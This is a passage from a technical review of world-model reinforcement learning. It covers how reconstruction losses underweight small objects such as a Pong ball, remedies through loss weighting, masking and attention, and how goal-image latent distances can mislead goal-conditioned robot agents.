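These are only examples, and the same fault can occur in several models. They also show that size isn't the only problem, since the paddle is larger than the ball, and a model that ignores actions can fail even if it reconstructs every object.

In the second test, a new policy learned from scratch inside each frozen model, using the original agent's learning method, and then played the real game. All five new policies did far worse than the original agents. STORM's new policy lost every point. DreamerV3's drop looks smaller only because the original agent was already losing, with a score of −5.5. That score is close to the published −4.0 that the paper cites, but well below the 18 that Ma and colleagues and Burchi and Timofte list for DreamerV3.

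These results come from one training run per agent and 20 games per policy. However, the pattern extends beyond Pong. For four of the models, the paper repeated the test on all 26 games of Atari 100K. The new policies scored lower in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. (DIAMOND would have taken too much computation.)

### Extra weight on the ball

The paper then added a second loss that covers only the ball. With mᵢ = 1 for colour values inside the ball and 0 elsewhere, this loss is

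L_ball = Σᵢ mᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / max(1, Σᵢ mᵢ)

and training minimises

image loss + λ × L_ball + the model's other losses

Dividing by the number of values inside the ball makes L_ball an average, so it doesn't shrink with the ball's area. The maximum prevents division by zero when the ball is out of play. If a model sums its image loss instead of averaging it, as DreamerV3 does, the paper multiplies L_ball by the number of values in the image to keep the two losses on the same scale. The paper finds the ball with SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, guided by a few hand-marked frames.

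In the ball example, the ball covers 1/1,024 of the image, so its values now count W = 1 + 1,024λ times as much as before. A missing ball therefore costs much more than a false one, which changes what an uncertain decoder should draw. If the ball is at a given spot with probability q, the loss is lowest when the decoder draws it there at a fraction

a = qW / (qW + 1 − q)

of its full contrast. Without the extra loss, W is 1 and the best contrast is simply q.

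| λ | Weight of the ball's values | Best contrast if all 1,024 positions are possible | Best contrast if 100 positions are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 103 | 9% | 51% |
| 1 | 1,025 | 50% | 91% |

At λ = 0.1, narrowing the ball's location to 100 possible positions removes 46% of the weighted loss, compared with about 1% without the extra term. Encoding even a rough position therefore lowers the loss substantially, and a network that learns the position gradually no longer has to increase its loss first. But at λ = 1, a decoder with no information about the position minimizes its loss by painting the whole screen at half the ball's contrast, so too much weight can make the decoder draw false balls instead of leaving the ball out.

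The paper tested the extra loss on all five models in the way described earlier for DreamerV3, using a fixed recording and policies trained only on generated images. For each model, the paper tried λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and reported the value that gave the highest average score in the real game:

| World model | No extra loss | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
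| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −21.0 | −13.4 | −21.0 | 5.8 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | −18.7 | −20.8 | 8.6 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −21.0 | −16.1 | −8.3 | 12.0 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | −8.0 | −20.8 | 11.7 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0 |

The ball's appearance and motion were also more realistic in frames from DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER. STORM's main fault was that it responded poorly to actions, which drawing the ball better wouldn't fix.

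DIAMOND predicts pixels directly, so its gain is evidence that a low weight on the ball can harm prediction even without the compact latents that Dreamer-style models use. Simulus encodes images as symbols and then trains a separate network to predict those symbols. The extra loss applied only to the first stage, so better encoding may explain the higher score. However, the generated frames showed no clear improvement, and the paper didn't probe any model's latents for the ball's position.

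The size of the gains is much less certain than it appears from the table. The paper chose λ using the same scores it reports, which favours values that happened to do well. TWISTER's three models at λ = 1 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. A badly chosen λ often gave worse results than no extra loss.

The paper's results on a second recording allow a stricter check. The first recording came from the DIAMOND agent and the second from the STORM agent. If the λ chosen on the first is used again on the second, most of the improvement disappears:

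| World model | λ chosen on the first recording | Gain on the first recording | Gain with the same λ on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.1 | 5.8 | −1.6 |
| DIAMOND | 0.01 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| TWISTER | 1 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Simulus | 0.01 | 11.7 | 1.8 |

Choosing λ again on the second recording gives gains of 1.8 to 4.6 points for these four models. The best λ might depend on the data, so the smaller gains don't prove that the first ones were luck. But changing the recording can affect the score more than changing the loss. Without extra weight on the ball, Simulus scored −16.8 with the first recording and 1.0 with the second.

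The Pong study therefore supports the idea that the ball's pixels can have too little weight, though less strongly than the headline gains suggest. Even the best models were still far from producing a policy that scores 21. The extra loss also works only for things a person can point to in the image, so it can't be used for a rule of the game, such as how the ball bounces, which has no pixels of its own to reweight.

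### Why a good agent can have a poor model

The original agents in the Pong study played much better than one would expect from their frozen models. One possible reason is that an agent's policy and world model train together. The model has to be accurate only for situations close to those the policy currently encounters, and new experience from the real game keeps correcting it. The generated frames looked consistent when the original policies chose the actions, and the faults became obvious only when a different policy took over.

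The paper tested this explanation by freezing the world models at different points while the policies kept learning. Training ran for one and a half times its normal length, and the freeze came after 50%, 75% or 100% of the normal length:

| Agent | Score if never frozen | Change if frozen at 50% | Change if frozen at 75% | Change if frozen at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.0 | −20.0 | −22.0 | −22.0 |
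| DIAMOND | 20.8 | −4.6 | −6.3 | −9.4 |
| TWISTER | 21.0 | −1.8 | −13.6 | −12.2 |
| Simulus | 14.8 | +5.7 | +3.4 | +4.1 |
| STORM | 20.4 | −27.6 | −8.8 | −0.4 |

DreamerV3 clearly depended on continued updates, while Simulus did better without them. Earlier freezing did more damage only in STORM, though it should have done so in every model if continued updates explained the whole gap. The paper concludes that they explain part of it.

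An agent can also score well even if the ball disappears from its predictions, because in the real game the encoder can find the ball again in the next frame. If a policy learns entirely from generated frames, its score depends much more on whether the ball stays in those frames.

### Choosing the important pixels in advance

To give the ball more weight, someone or something must first identify it. The clearest approach is for a person to mark the important objects. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) does this with a version of DreamerV3 called Segmentation Dreamer. The encoder receives the full image, but the decoder redraws only the important objects, with everything else blanked out. The agent needs the object masks only during training.

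A blank background, like any static one, needs no latent capacity, so masking would remove all 492 units of error from the earlier video background. The decoder must still learn where there is no ball, because drawing one on the blank background increases the error. But the ball's contribution to the loss relative to other marked objects, such as a robot arm, still depends on area and contrast.

Kim and colleagues trained agents on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks with videos of driving cars in the background. Ordinary DreamerV3 failed on all six. With perfect masks from the simulator, Segmentation Dreamer generally matched a DreamerV3 agent trained without the videos.

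The exception was Cheetah Run. At first, the mask included only the robot's body, and the agent did worse than DreamerV3 did on a plain background. Kim and colleagues had overlooked the ground, which affects how the robot moves, so the mask removed useful information along with the distractions. Adding the ground to the mask made learning faster and brought the score closer to DreamerV3's.

Perfect masks are rarely available outside a simulator, so Kim and colleagues also adapted segmentation models using 1, 5 or 10 marked images. One marked image wasn't enough to find the small objects in Reacher Easy reliably. A mask that misses an object can do serious harm, because it trains the decoder to output background where the object is.

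To solve this, they trained a second decoder to predict the mask from the latent. Where this decoder detected an important object but the segmentation model didn't, they ignored the image reconstruction error. With masks based on a single example, this raised the score from 415 to 597 on Reacher Easy, from 486 to 619 on Cheetah Run and from 557 to 730 on Walker Run.

The second decoder didn't influence the latent. When Kim and colleagues let it, the Reacher Easy score fell from 597 to 273, so an extra loss on an object doesn't always help. An object's outline lacks details that the agent may need, and learning to predict the outline can interfere with learning the rest.

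On six Meta-World robot-arm tasks, also with video backgrounds, Segmentation Dreamer's advantage was clearest when the object was small, as in Coffee Button. The pixel-weight explanation predicts this, but the tasks also differ in difficulty and training time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of object size.

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, provide more direct evidence about latents. Their method, MaskLAM, trains a model on video without recorded actions. An encoder compares two frames and produces a latent that should represent the action taken between them. A decoder then predicts the next frame from the current one and this latent. With an ordinary pixel loss, the latent can also encode changes in the background. MaskLAM instead counts errors only inside a mask of the agent's body and divides them by the mask's area.

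A linear probe then predicted the true actions from the frozen latents. The table compares MaskLAM, using perfect masks, with LAPO, the method it modifies. Lower probe error is better, and policy performance is scaled so that an expert policy scores 1.

| Setting | Probe error: LAPO | Probe error: MaskLAM | Policy: LAPO | Policy: MaskLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, plain | 0.297 | 0.205 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
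| Control Suite, distractions | 0.511 | 0.206 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Meta-World, plain | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Meta-World, distractions | 0.309 | 0.088 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

When Fechner and colleagues removed the masked loss but kept their other changes, the probe error more than doubled, so the choice of pixels in the loss can change what a latent contains. In scenes with distractions, a 64-number latent trained with the masked loss was as informative as a 256-number latent trained without it, which suggests the background had been using capacity. Masks from SAM 2 worked almost as well as perfect ones.

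The results in the plain settings also fit the earlier argument about static backgrounds. Masking didn't help on plain Meta-World, where the background has little variation to encode, but it helped on the plain Control Suite tasks, perhaps because the camera follows the robot and the floor moves through the image.

MaskLAM's loss would have to change to preserve a small, uniform ball. If only errors inside the ball count, a decoder can reduce the loss to zero by painting the whole image the ball's colour, without encoding where the ball is. MaskLAM is less vulnerable to this because a robot's body has several parts and its appearance changes as it moves. The Pong study avoids the problem by keeping the ordinary image loss, and Segmentation Dreamer by requiring a blank background.

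Small objects also need more accurate masks. Fechner and colleagues shrank or expanded their masks by up to three pixels, and MaskLAM still had a lower probe error than the other methods trained without action labels. But shrinking the mask of a 2×2 ball by one pixel on every side leaves no mask at all.

Marking objects in advance works best when there are only a few and people know what they look like. Kim and colleagues give autonomous driving as a difficult case, because a driver must avoid obstacles that nobody can list beforehand.

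### Letting a controller or the model choose

If a controller for the task already exists, its behaviour can show which pixels matter. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, cover one small patch of an image at a time and measure how much the controller's action changes. Each pixel's importance ψ is the average change over all the patches that cover it, rescaled from 0 to 1. Its error in the reconstruction loss then gets the weight

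w = w_low + (w_high − w_low) × ψ

This method needs no list of objects. Because the patches overlap, pixels near the ball also gain weight, so drawing a false ball beside the real one adds more to the loss. But errors in the controller carry over to the weights. If the controller's own latent lacks the ball, covering the ball won't change the action, and the ball will get the lowest weight.

Geng and colleagues use the importance weights to train a decoder that draws images directly from known physical quantities, such as a car's position. There is no learned latent, so the results concern only the decoder. They also add a loss that penalizes differences between the controller's actions on real and generated images. On MountainCar, a task in which a car must climb a hill, this extra loss reduced the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018, even though the squared image error rose from 0.0023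 to 0.0029. Both versions used the importance weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much those weights helped.

Other methods learn during training which parts of an image to attend to. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) divides each 64×64 image into an 8×8 grid. Its version of DreamerV3 uses the previous latent to predict how much attention each cell should get, then dims the low-attention cells before encoding the image. The decoder reconstructs the dimmed image rather than the original. One extra loss discourages attention to too many cells. Another, similar to one in MuDreamer, trains the model to identify the agent's last action from the change between two frames.

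With a random natural image behind the robot in every frame, TaskSense averaged 490 over six tasks, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. On plain backgrounds, TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777, although Islam and Huber say that TaskSense matches DreamerV3 there. On Walker Run with a plain background, TaskSense scored only 474, compared with 724 for DreamerV3, so its selectivity seems to have discarded something useful for that task.

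TaskSense's attention focused on the legs in Cheetah Run, which show which action the robot took. A ball in free flight would benefit less from this loss, as with MuDreamer's version. Islam and Huber acknowledge that the features that reveal an action may differ from those that matter for reward. Predicting attention from the previous latent could make this harder, since the model can't work out which cell the ball is in from a latent that omits the ball. If the model then dims that cell, the encoder may miss the ball too.

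*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) uses an attention mechanism that relies on actions and also learns to favour content that helps to match consecutive frames. One latent holds the parts of the image that the mechanism selects, and a second holds the rest. The decoder uses both to redraw the image, but the world model uses only the first to predict the future. The reconstruction loss can't change where the attention goes, so a large background can't attract attention simply by causing a large error.

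One test of StarWM used an artificial scene called NoisyShape, in which a shape appears in front of random video frames. The agent's actions change the shape's colour, form and size, but its position is random in every frame, so no model can predict it. Probes recovered the position almost perfectly from DreamerV3's latent, but the form was much harder to recover after 15 predicted steps. StarWM kept the colour, form and size almost perfectly over those 15 steps and discarded most of the information about position. When the shape moved along a predictable path, StarWM kept its position too.

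This is good evidence that a reconstruction loss can make a latent encode details that are useless for prediction. But StarWM prioritizes details by how predictable they are, so it could neglect an unpredictable target that is essential to a task. Zhang and colleagues found that adding reward prediction helped StarWM follow important objects that move without being controlled, though this brings back the problem of rare rewards.

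Very small objects may be difficult for both attention methods. TaskSense selects among cells 8 pixels wide, and a 2×2 ball covers only a sixteenth of a cell. StarWM selects among the cells of an internal feature map that is also coarser than the image. Selecting the right cell removes most of the background, but the latent representation could still keep other content from that cell instead of the ball.

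### Replacing the pixel loss

Removing the pixel loss avoids weighting by area, but the replacement loss must still penalize the encoder for leaving out the ball. In Dreaming, for example, the agent succeeded on Reacher-hard only after random crops changed the matching task.

Kim and colleagues' comparison included two decoder-free agents based on Dreamer. DreamerPro groups similar images together, while RePo keeps information that helps predict rewards and removes as much of the rest as it can. Both generally did worse than Segmentation Dreamer on the Meta-World tasks, and the gap was larger when the objects were small. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the agents' tendency to underestimate small objects. Apart from Segmentation Dreamer, RePo was the strongest agent when rewards were frequent, but it did badly when they were rare, as one would expect because it uses reward to decide what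 to keep.

R2-Dreamer (2026) replaces the decoder with a loss that reduces redundancy in the latent. In the NoisyShape tests, probes had trouble recovering the shape's properties from R2-Dreamer's latent even before any prediction, so the encoder had failed to keep them. DreamerV3, by contrast, lost the shape's form during prediction. Zhang and colleagues attribute R2-Dreamer's failure to the random backgrounds, which leave its loss with too little signal. The shape isn't especially small, so this result is more about distracting backgrounds than about size.

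Another option is to represent objects separately from the start. The Pong study mentions OC-STORM, a successor to STORM that adds object-centred representations based on a few annotated examples. A ball with its own representation doesn't need to cover many pixels to be kept. But whoever annotates the examples must know in advance that the ball matters.

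## What a goal embedding asks for when the object is weakly encoded

When the goal is an image, the encoder affects the agent's reward as well as its view of the scene. Suppose a robot's goal is a picture of a ball in a cup, with the robot's arm beside it. The reward is computed by comparing the latent of this picture with the latent of the robot's current camera image. If neither latent encodes the ball, the reward depends only on the arm and the rest of the scene.

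### Rewarding a small latent distance

Nair and colleagues call their method RIG, short for reinforcement learning with imagined goals. It works like this:

1. A robot acts at random, and a β-VAE trains on the camera images (10,000 of them in most of the simulated tasks).
2. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latents z and z_g. Each latent is the mean of the encoder's distribution, without the random draw.
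3. The policy receives both latents and chooses an action.
4. The reward is −‖z′ − z_g‖, where z′ is the latent after the action.

During practice, the agent sets its own goals by sampling from a distribution fitted to the VAE's latents. A person supplies a goal image only after training. Neither the policy nor the reward ever has access to an object's true position.

RIG can work well. When a real robot arm used it to push a puck, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its goal over 15 attempts, compared with 14.9 cm for a method that worked directly on the images and used squared pixel error as its reward. The VAE must therefore have encoded the puck's position at least roughly, even though it was trained by reconstruction. In simulated pushing, Nair and colleagues changed only the reward and found that the agent learned faster with latent distance than with pixel error.

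### From pixel differences to latent distances

In a linear autoencoder, we can calculate exactly how much each part of the scene counts. Suppose the encoder records the image's position along K directions that are at right angles and have length one (orthonormal directions). If the current image and the goal image differ by dₖ along direction k, then

‖z − z_g‖² = d₁² + d₂² + … + d_K²

This distance is the squared pixel distance without the discarded directions. Anything the encoder keeps counts in proportion to its area and the square of its contrast, as it did in the reconstruction loss. If the latent fully keeps the 2×2 ball, moving the ball to a position that doesn't overlap the old one adds 15.36. Moving an 8×8-pixel arm tip with the same contrast adds 246, or 16 times as much. If the latent keeps only 3% of the ball's variance, like the 32-dimensional one in the earlier example, the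 ball adds only about 0.47.

The formula requires the directions to be orthonormal, which training on squared error alone doesn't guarantee, because the decoder can undo any reversible stretching of the latent. Two autoencoders with identical reconstructions can therefore give quite different distances in latent space.

The KL term of a VAE removes most of this freedom by pulling every latent dimension towards the same reference distribution. In the best linear VAE with β = 1, an image's position along a direction of variance λ is multiplied by √(λ − σ²)/λ to give the encoder's mean. A difference of d along that direction therefore adds

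(1 − σ²/λ) × d²/λ

to the squared latent distance. Since d²/λ is the squared difference measured in standard deviations, the weight on it is 1 − σ²/λ. (For other values of β, βσ² takes the place of σ².) Below the variance threshold derived earlier, the encoder ignores the direction and the weight is zero. The weight also equals 1 − e^(−2I), where I is the number of nats the latent carries about the direction.

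At σ² = 1, this gives:

| Variance λ | Nats | Weight | Average squared difference in pixels | Average squared difference in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.70 | 0.97 | 60 | 1.93 |
| 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |

(The averages are over pairs of images drawn at random.)

The VAE gives small variations more relative weight than pixel distance does, provided it encodes them at all. In pixels, a typical change along the first direction is 25 times as large as one along the second, but in the latent it is only about 6 times as large. Increasing λ from 30 to 300 would barely change the weight. Near the threshold, however, the weight falls quickly, and the third direction disappears from the latent although its variance is only a fifth smaller than the second's.

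If a nonlinear VAE recorded the ball's position precisely in two latent dimensions, the KL term would push both towards the same spread as the dimensions that describe the arm. A typical change in the ball's position would then move the embedding about as much as a typical change in the arm's, however few pixels the ball covered. The arm might still dominate if it used more dimensions.

This may partly explain why latent distance worked better than pixel error in RIG. Nair and colleagues also tried dividing each squared latent difference by the variance of the encoder's noise in that dimension. In the linear model, this cancels the rescaling and gives (1 − σ²/λ) × d²/σ², which again weights differences by their size in pixels. The scaled distance performed much worse than plain latent distance on simulated pushing. They suspect that very small variances made some rewards enormous. The return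 to pixel weighting could also explain the result, though the linear formulas are only a rough guide because their VAE was nonlinear and used a Bernoulli loss.

### Ball in cup, arm beside it

To see what these weights do to a goal, suppose the ball is in the cup in half of the training images and at one fixed spot beside it in the other half. Its position then varies along a single direction, with a variance of 1.5nΔ² for a ball of n pixels and contrast Δ. At σ² = 1, three different balls give the three cases we need:

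- A 2×2 ball with a contrast of 0.4 has a variance of 0.96 and is absent from the latent.
- A 2×2 ball with a contrast of 0.45 has a variance of about 1.2 and a weight of 0.17.
- A 5×6 ball with a contrast of 0.8 has a variance of about 30 and a weight of 0.97.

The usual 2×2 ball, with a contrast of 0.8, would have a weight of 0.74 here. If it could move anywhere in the image, a linear VAE would give it no weight, as shown earlier.

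Let the arm's position also vary along one direction, with a variance of 30. The goal image shows the ball in the cup and the arm beside it. A ball outside the cup is two standard deviations from the goal. The table gives the squared latent distance to the goal for four final states, two of which have the arm one standard deviation out of place:

| Final state | Ball absent from latent | Ball weakly encoded | Ball well encoded |
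|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, arm in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball outside, arm in place | 0 | 0.67 | 3.87 |
| Ball in cup, arm out of place | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Ball outside, arm out of place | 0.97 | 1.63 | 4.83 |

If the ball is absent from the latent, the agent can earn the highest possible reward just by moving its arm into place. It earns less if it puts the ball in the cup but leaves its arm out of place, even though the person would probably prefer that to an empty cup.

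When the ball is weakly encoded, the state that matches the whole goal image again scores highest. But an agent that can match only the arm or the ball still scores higher by matching the arm. The ball matters more than the arm only in the last column. Weak encoding therefore harms only an agent that has to compromise or that stops improving before it matches both.

### The argument, premise by premise

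The case for worrying about an omitted object has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The encoder produces the same latent whether the ball is in the cup or outside it.
2. The goal reaches the agent only through the latent.
3. So two states that differ only in the ball earn the same reward.
4. So an agent can reach the goal, as its reward measures it, without completing the task.

The step to the third line holds for any reward computed from the current and goal latents, including a learned one. If the representation does not encode the ball at all, changing the distance measure can't help.

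The encoder often does keep the object, though. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) presents LEXA, an agent that uses a world model trained by reconstruction and learns without rewards from the environment. Given only a goal image after training, LEXA scored 969 out of 1,000 on Cup Catch and 937 on Reacher Hard. The runs used early stopping, which may have inflated the scores, but they could hardly be this high if the latents had lost the ball or the target. A reconstruction-trained agent can therefore reach the literal goal "ball in cup", at least against a plain background.

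A weaker premise, that the latents for the two ball positions are nearly the same, is easier to defend. The rewards would then be nearly the same too, and small errors elsewhere could outweigh the difference between them.

Even when the arm's position usually reveals the ball's in the training images, an agent can match the arm without moving the ball. Suppose the arm stands beside the cup mostly after dropping the ball in, so the ball is in the cup in 90% of the images that show the arm there. An agent that starts with the ball on the table can move its arm straight to the cup and leave the ball on the table. The correlation came from how the data was collected, and matching the arm's position doesn't preserve it. A physical link is more dependable. A robot that holds a door by its handle can't bring its hand to the right place without moving the door.

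The goal can also reach the agent outside the latent, as it did when Ferraro and colleagues gave Dreamer's policy the target's coordinates. But an extra input helps convey the goal only if it is included in the comparison with the goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) gives its world model a ball's state as well as the encoded image, but its planner compares only the image embeddings with the goal. The ball's state can therefore improve the model's predictions without specifying where the ball should end up.

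Memory can help an agent keep track of a ball that is temporarily hidden, but a single goal image has no earlier frames that could supply a missing ball. If the goal image's latent lacks the ball, the agent may have the ball's exact current position but not its target position.

The last step shows only that the task may fail. The ball might end up in the cup by accident. It might also get in the arm's way, which would give the agent a reason to move it, though not necessarily into the cup. How often the task succeeds then depends on the environment and the starting position, which the latent distance doesn't measure.

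### Agents that match the arm

*ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of failure in simulated robot tasks. Its baseline, Skew-Fit, uses a single VAE of the whole scene for both the policy and the reward, as RIG does. In two tasks, the arm had to push a puck around hurdles. When the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places, Skew-Fit's policy moved the arm to its position in the image and left the puck where it was.

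ROLL uses a second VAE that encodes only the object. To train it, ROLL removes the static background from each image, then uses another network to remove the robot. Both VAEs are trained with a reconstruction loss and a KL term, and the object VAE has an additional loss for handling hidden objects. The policy receives the current scene as a whole-scene latent, but the goal and the reward come from the object latent.

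ROLL learned much faster than Skew-Fit and ended closer to the goal in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, opening a door, the final results were similar. The door is large, and the arm can't bring its hand to the goal position without moving the door as easily as it can avoid moving the objects in the other tasks, so either the door's size or the physical link could explain why Skew-Fit's whole-scene latent was good enough.

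Latent distances from the object VAE also followed the objects' true distances from the goal much more closely in all five tasks. In an ablation on one of the hurdle tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the object VAE with the whole-scene VAE and kept everything else the same, and the policy failed to learn at all. This is good evidence that the arm and background were distorting the reward.

ROLL's policy received the current scene as a whole-scene latent and pushed the puck successfully, so that latent must have contained useful information about the puck's position. (The whole-scene VAE kept training on images from the policy's attempts, so ROLL's version may have encoded the puck better than Skew-Fit's did.) The puck seems to have been encoded but to have had too little influence on the latent distance. A more direct test would start from one image, move only the puck or only the arm,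 and compare how much each move changes the latent.

ROLL also passes its object latent through a recurrent network, which gives it memory of earlier frames, and trains that network to give the same output when part of the object is hidden. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed 85% of the puck's pixels from one frame of a sequence and looked for the unobstructed frame with the closest latent. The puck's position in the two frames differed by an average of about 1 cm with the full method, 2.2 cm with memory but without the training on hidden objects, and 3.1 cm without memory.

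Mendonca and colleagues changed the distance measure instead of the encoder. One version of LEXA rewards the agent when the current and goal latents point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. The other uses temporal distance. A network learns from imagined sequences to predict how many steps separate two image embeddings, and the reward increases as that number gets smaller.

Both versions train on images without rewards, then receive goal images from four sets of tasks. These are the success rates:

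| Tasks | What has to match the goal | Cosine | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboKitchen | Objects such as a kettle, cabinet and light switch | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| RoboBins | A robot arm and two blocks | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Quadruped | The robot's pose | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Walker | The robot's pose | 73.1% | 36.7% |

Temporal distance worked better than cosine similarity when objects mattered, but cosine similarity worked better when only the robot did. Mendonca and colleagues explain that an agent rewarded for matching the whole image tends to match the robot's position, which is easy, and ignore the objects. Temporal distance gives the robot less weight because the robot can move in a few steps, whereas moving an object takes longer. An object's weight then depends on how many steps it takes to move, and its area matters only insofar as it affects whether the encoder represents the object.

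Object size may also have contributed. The gap was wider in the kitchen than in RoboBins, and Mendonca and colleagues note that the kitchen's objects are less clearly visible than the blocks. But the world model learned by reconstruction in both cases, so the success of the temporal version suggests that reconstruction-trained encoders had kept enough information about many of these objects. The comparison is imperfect because each agent gathered some of its own training images, and because the cosine version compares full latent states while the temporal version compares image embeddings.

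Ferraro and colleagues compared both versions of LEXA with an object-centred model called FOCUS. To make a goal image, the simulator placed the object at its target position without using the arm to carry it there. The arm's position in such an image may be one from which it couldn't have moved the object, so the agent learns little about how to complete the task by matching it.

LEXA with cosine similarity did best on Reacher, where nothing moves except the arm. It failed on the three tasks with a separate object, and Ferraro and colleagues attribute this to the method matching the robot arm, the most prominent thing in the image. The temporal version generally did poorly too, in contrast to Mendonca and colleagues' results. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that it needed more data than the million steps in their fixed dataset.

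FOCUS extracts a separate latent for each object and learns to reconstruct the object's pixels, outline and position from it. Its reward compares only the object's current latent with its latent in the goal image. FOCUS scored higher than both versions of LEXA on the three object tasks. With target coordinates, it averaged 0.70 out of 1 over all four tasks. Replacing the coordinates with a goal image lowered its score by only about 10%.

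These results agree with ROLL's, and again the successful method kept a pixel loss. However, FOCUS requires object masks during training, and it also reconstructs each object's position, which gives that position extra weight in the loss. The comparison therefore shows that object latents can make goal images work, but not whether the separate latent or the extra training on positions contributed more.

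### Reconstructing the difference from the goal

A goal image can also influence what the model learns to encode. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) starts from a theorem about which prediction errors matter to a planner that chooses the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. The planner's choice is within ε of the best one if two conditions hold. The error in the best sequence's predicted cost must be less than ε, and for every sequence whose true cost exceeds the best sequence's by more than ε, the error must be less than that gap minus ε.

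If the distances for the well-encoded ball are the true costs in the cup example, leaving the ball outside and putting the arm in place has a true cost of 3.87. If the latent lacks the ball, the predicted cost is 0. The error is as large as the sequence's disadvantage, so the theorem no longer guarantees a good choice. With the weakly encoded ball, the predicted cost is 0.67 and the error is 3.2. The guarantee still holds if ε is less than 0.67, which leaves little room for errors in predicting the best sequence.

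The theorem allows large errors for actions that are clearly bad. In a simple navigation test, adding noise to the predictions for the best tenth of the action sequences greatly reduced the success rate, while adding it to the worst tenth had almost no effect. An ordinary reconstruction loss penalises an error in a promising sequence no more than the same error in a useless one.

The proposed solution, GAP, gives the encoder both the current image and the goal image. The decoder reconstructs the difference between the two, and the model predicts how this difference will change with the agent's actions. During training, the last frame of each recorded sequence serves as the goal, so training requires no labels.

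Anything that looks the same in both images disappears from the difference. If only the 2×2 ball has moved, only the pixels at its old and new positions are left to reconstruct. A background that is the same in every scene would have needed no latent capacity anyway, so GAP helps more with things that vary between scenes but should stay where they are, such as other blocks on a table.

Any other change between the two images still adds squared error, which can exceed the ball's. If the 8×8 arm tip has also moved, it adds 16 times as much as the ball. If the lighting drifts with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the two images were taken independently, the brightness difference adds 61.4 on average, four times as much as the misplaced ball. *Goal-Aware Prediction* describes its method as likely to be less suitable for scenes with changing light or moving distractions.

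In simulated tasks with three blocks and a door, GAP succeeded 10 to 20 percentage points more often than the other methods on three of four tasks, with 200 attempts per task. The other methods included RIG and a standard model that reconstructed full images. Across 1,000 random action sequences, GAP had the highest average prediction error of the models tested but the lowest error on the ten best sequences, a pattern that is preferable under the theorem.

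In a single example from a test on recordings of real robots, the standard video model did not predict the movement of a small spoon, but the same model with GAP did. Across the recordings, giving the model the goal lowered its prediction error on goal-reaching sequences about as much with the full image as with the difference, so the subtraction may not have caused that improvement.

### When the object is encoded but the distance misleads

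Several studies from 2026 examine planners whose latents do encode the object, or at least enough information to predict its movement. Most of these planners use encoders trained without a pixel loss, so the planners' problems can't all come from reconstruction.

Singh's two-room example comes from LeWorldModel, whose encoder learned to predict future latents. The latent contained the agent's position, but the latent distance depended little on it. The distance averaged 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, 20.0 for those 60 to 80 units apart, and 19.9 for those more than 150 units apart. It therefore gave the planner little basis for distinguishing distant positions. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and in 26 of its 37 failures on the faraway goals, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started.

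Singh tried two replacements for this distance. Measuring the distance between positions recovered by a linear probe raised success on the faraway goals to 88%. A network that predicted the number of steps between two frames raised it to 98%, although its output tracked straight-line distance less accurately than the probe-based distance did. The environment has a wall with a doorway, and for positions the same distance apart, the network gave a cost 24% higher on average when the wall was between them, whereas squared latent distance gave a cost 4% lower.

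The improvement depended on the world model. With the official LeWorldModel weights, success rose from 14% to 70% using the recovered positions, but only to 34% using the learned number of steps. Singh found that this model's predicted latents drifted further from those of real images, which made the learned network unreliable but affected a simple linear probe less.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos found a similar problem with I-JEPA, an image encoder trained to predict the latents of hidden parts of an image. They froze the encoder and trained a world model to predict its output. The task was to move a ball to a goal, either through a doorway or around an obstacle in a maze. The planner averaged the squared differences over 256 image patches, each with 1,280 numbers.

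This distance often worked when the ball was near its goal. When a wall separated them, the distance could be small even though the route was long. In the doorway task, the planner succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts when the ball started in the same room as the goal, but in only 6 of 25 when it started in the other room. The latent did encode the ball, since the planner usually succeeded when no wall was in the way.

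Their solution was a small network, or adapter, that changes the embeddings only when the planner compares them with the goal. It learned mainly from the order of frames in successful attempts, where later frames should usually be closer to the goal. After training, the planner succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts from the other room. The table compares the overall results with Singh's:

| Encoder and its training loss | Task | Success with original distance | Success with learned distance |
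|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, latent prediction | Two rooms, goals 100 steps away | 26% | 98% |
| I-JEPA, latent prediction | Two rooms with a doorway | 54% | 98% |
| I-JEPA, latent prediction | Maze with an obstacle | 82% | 96% |

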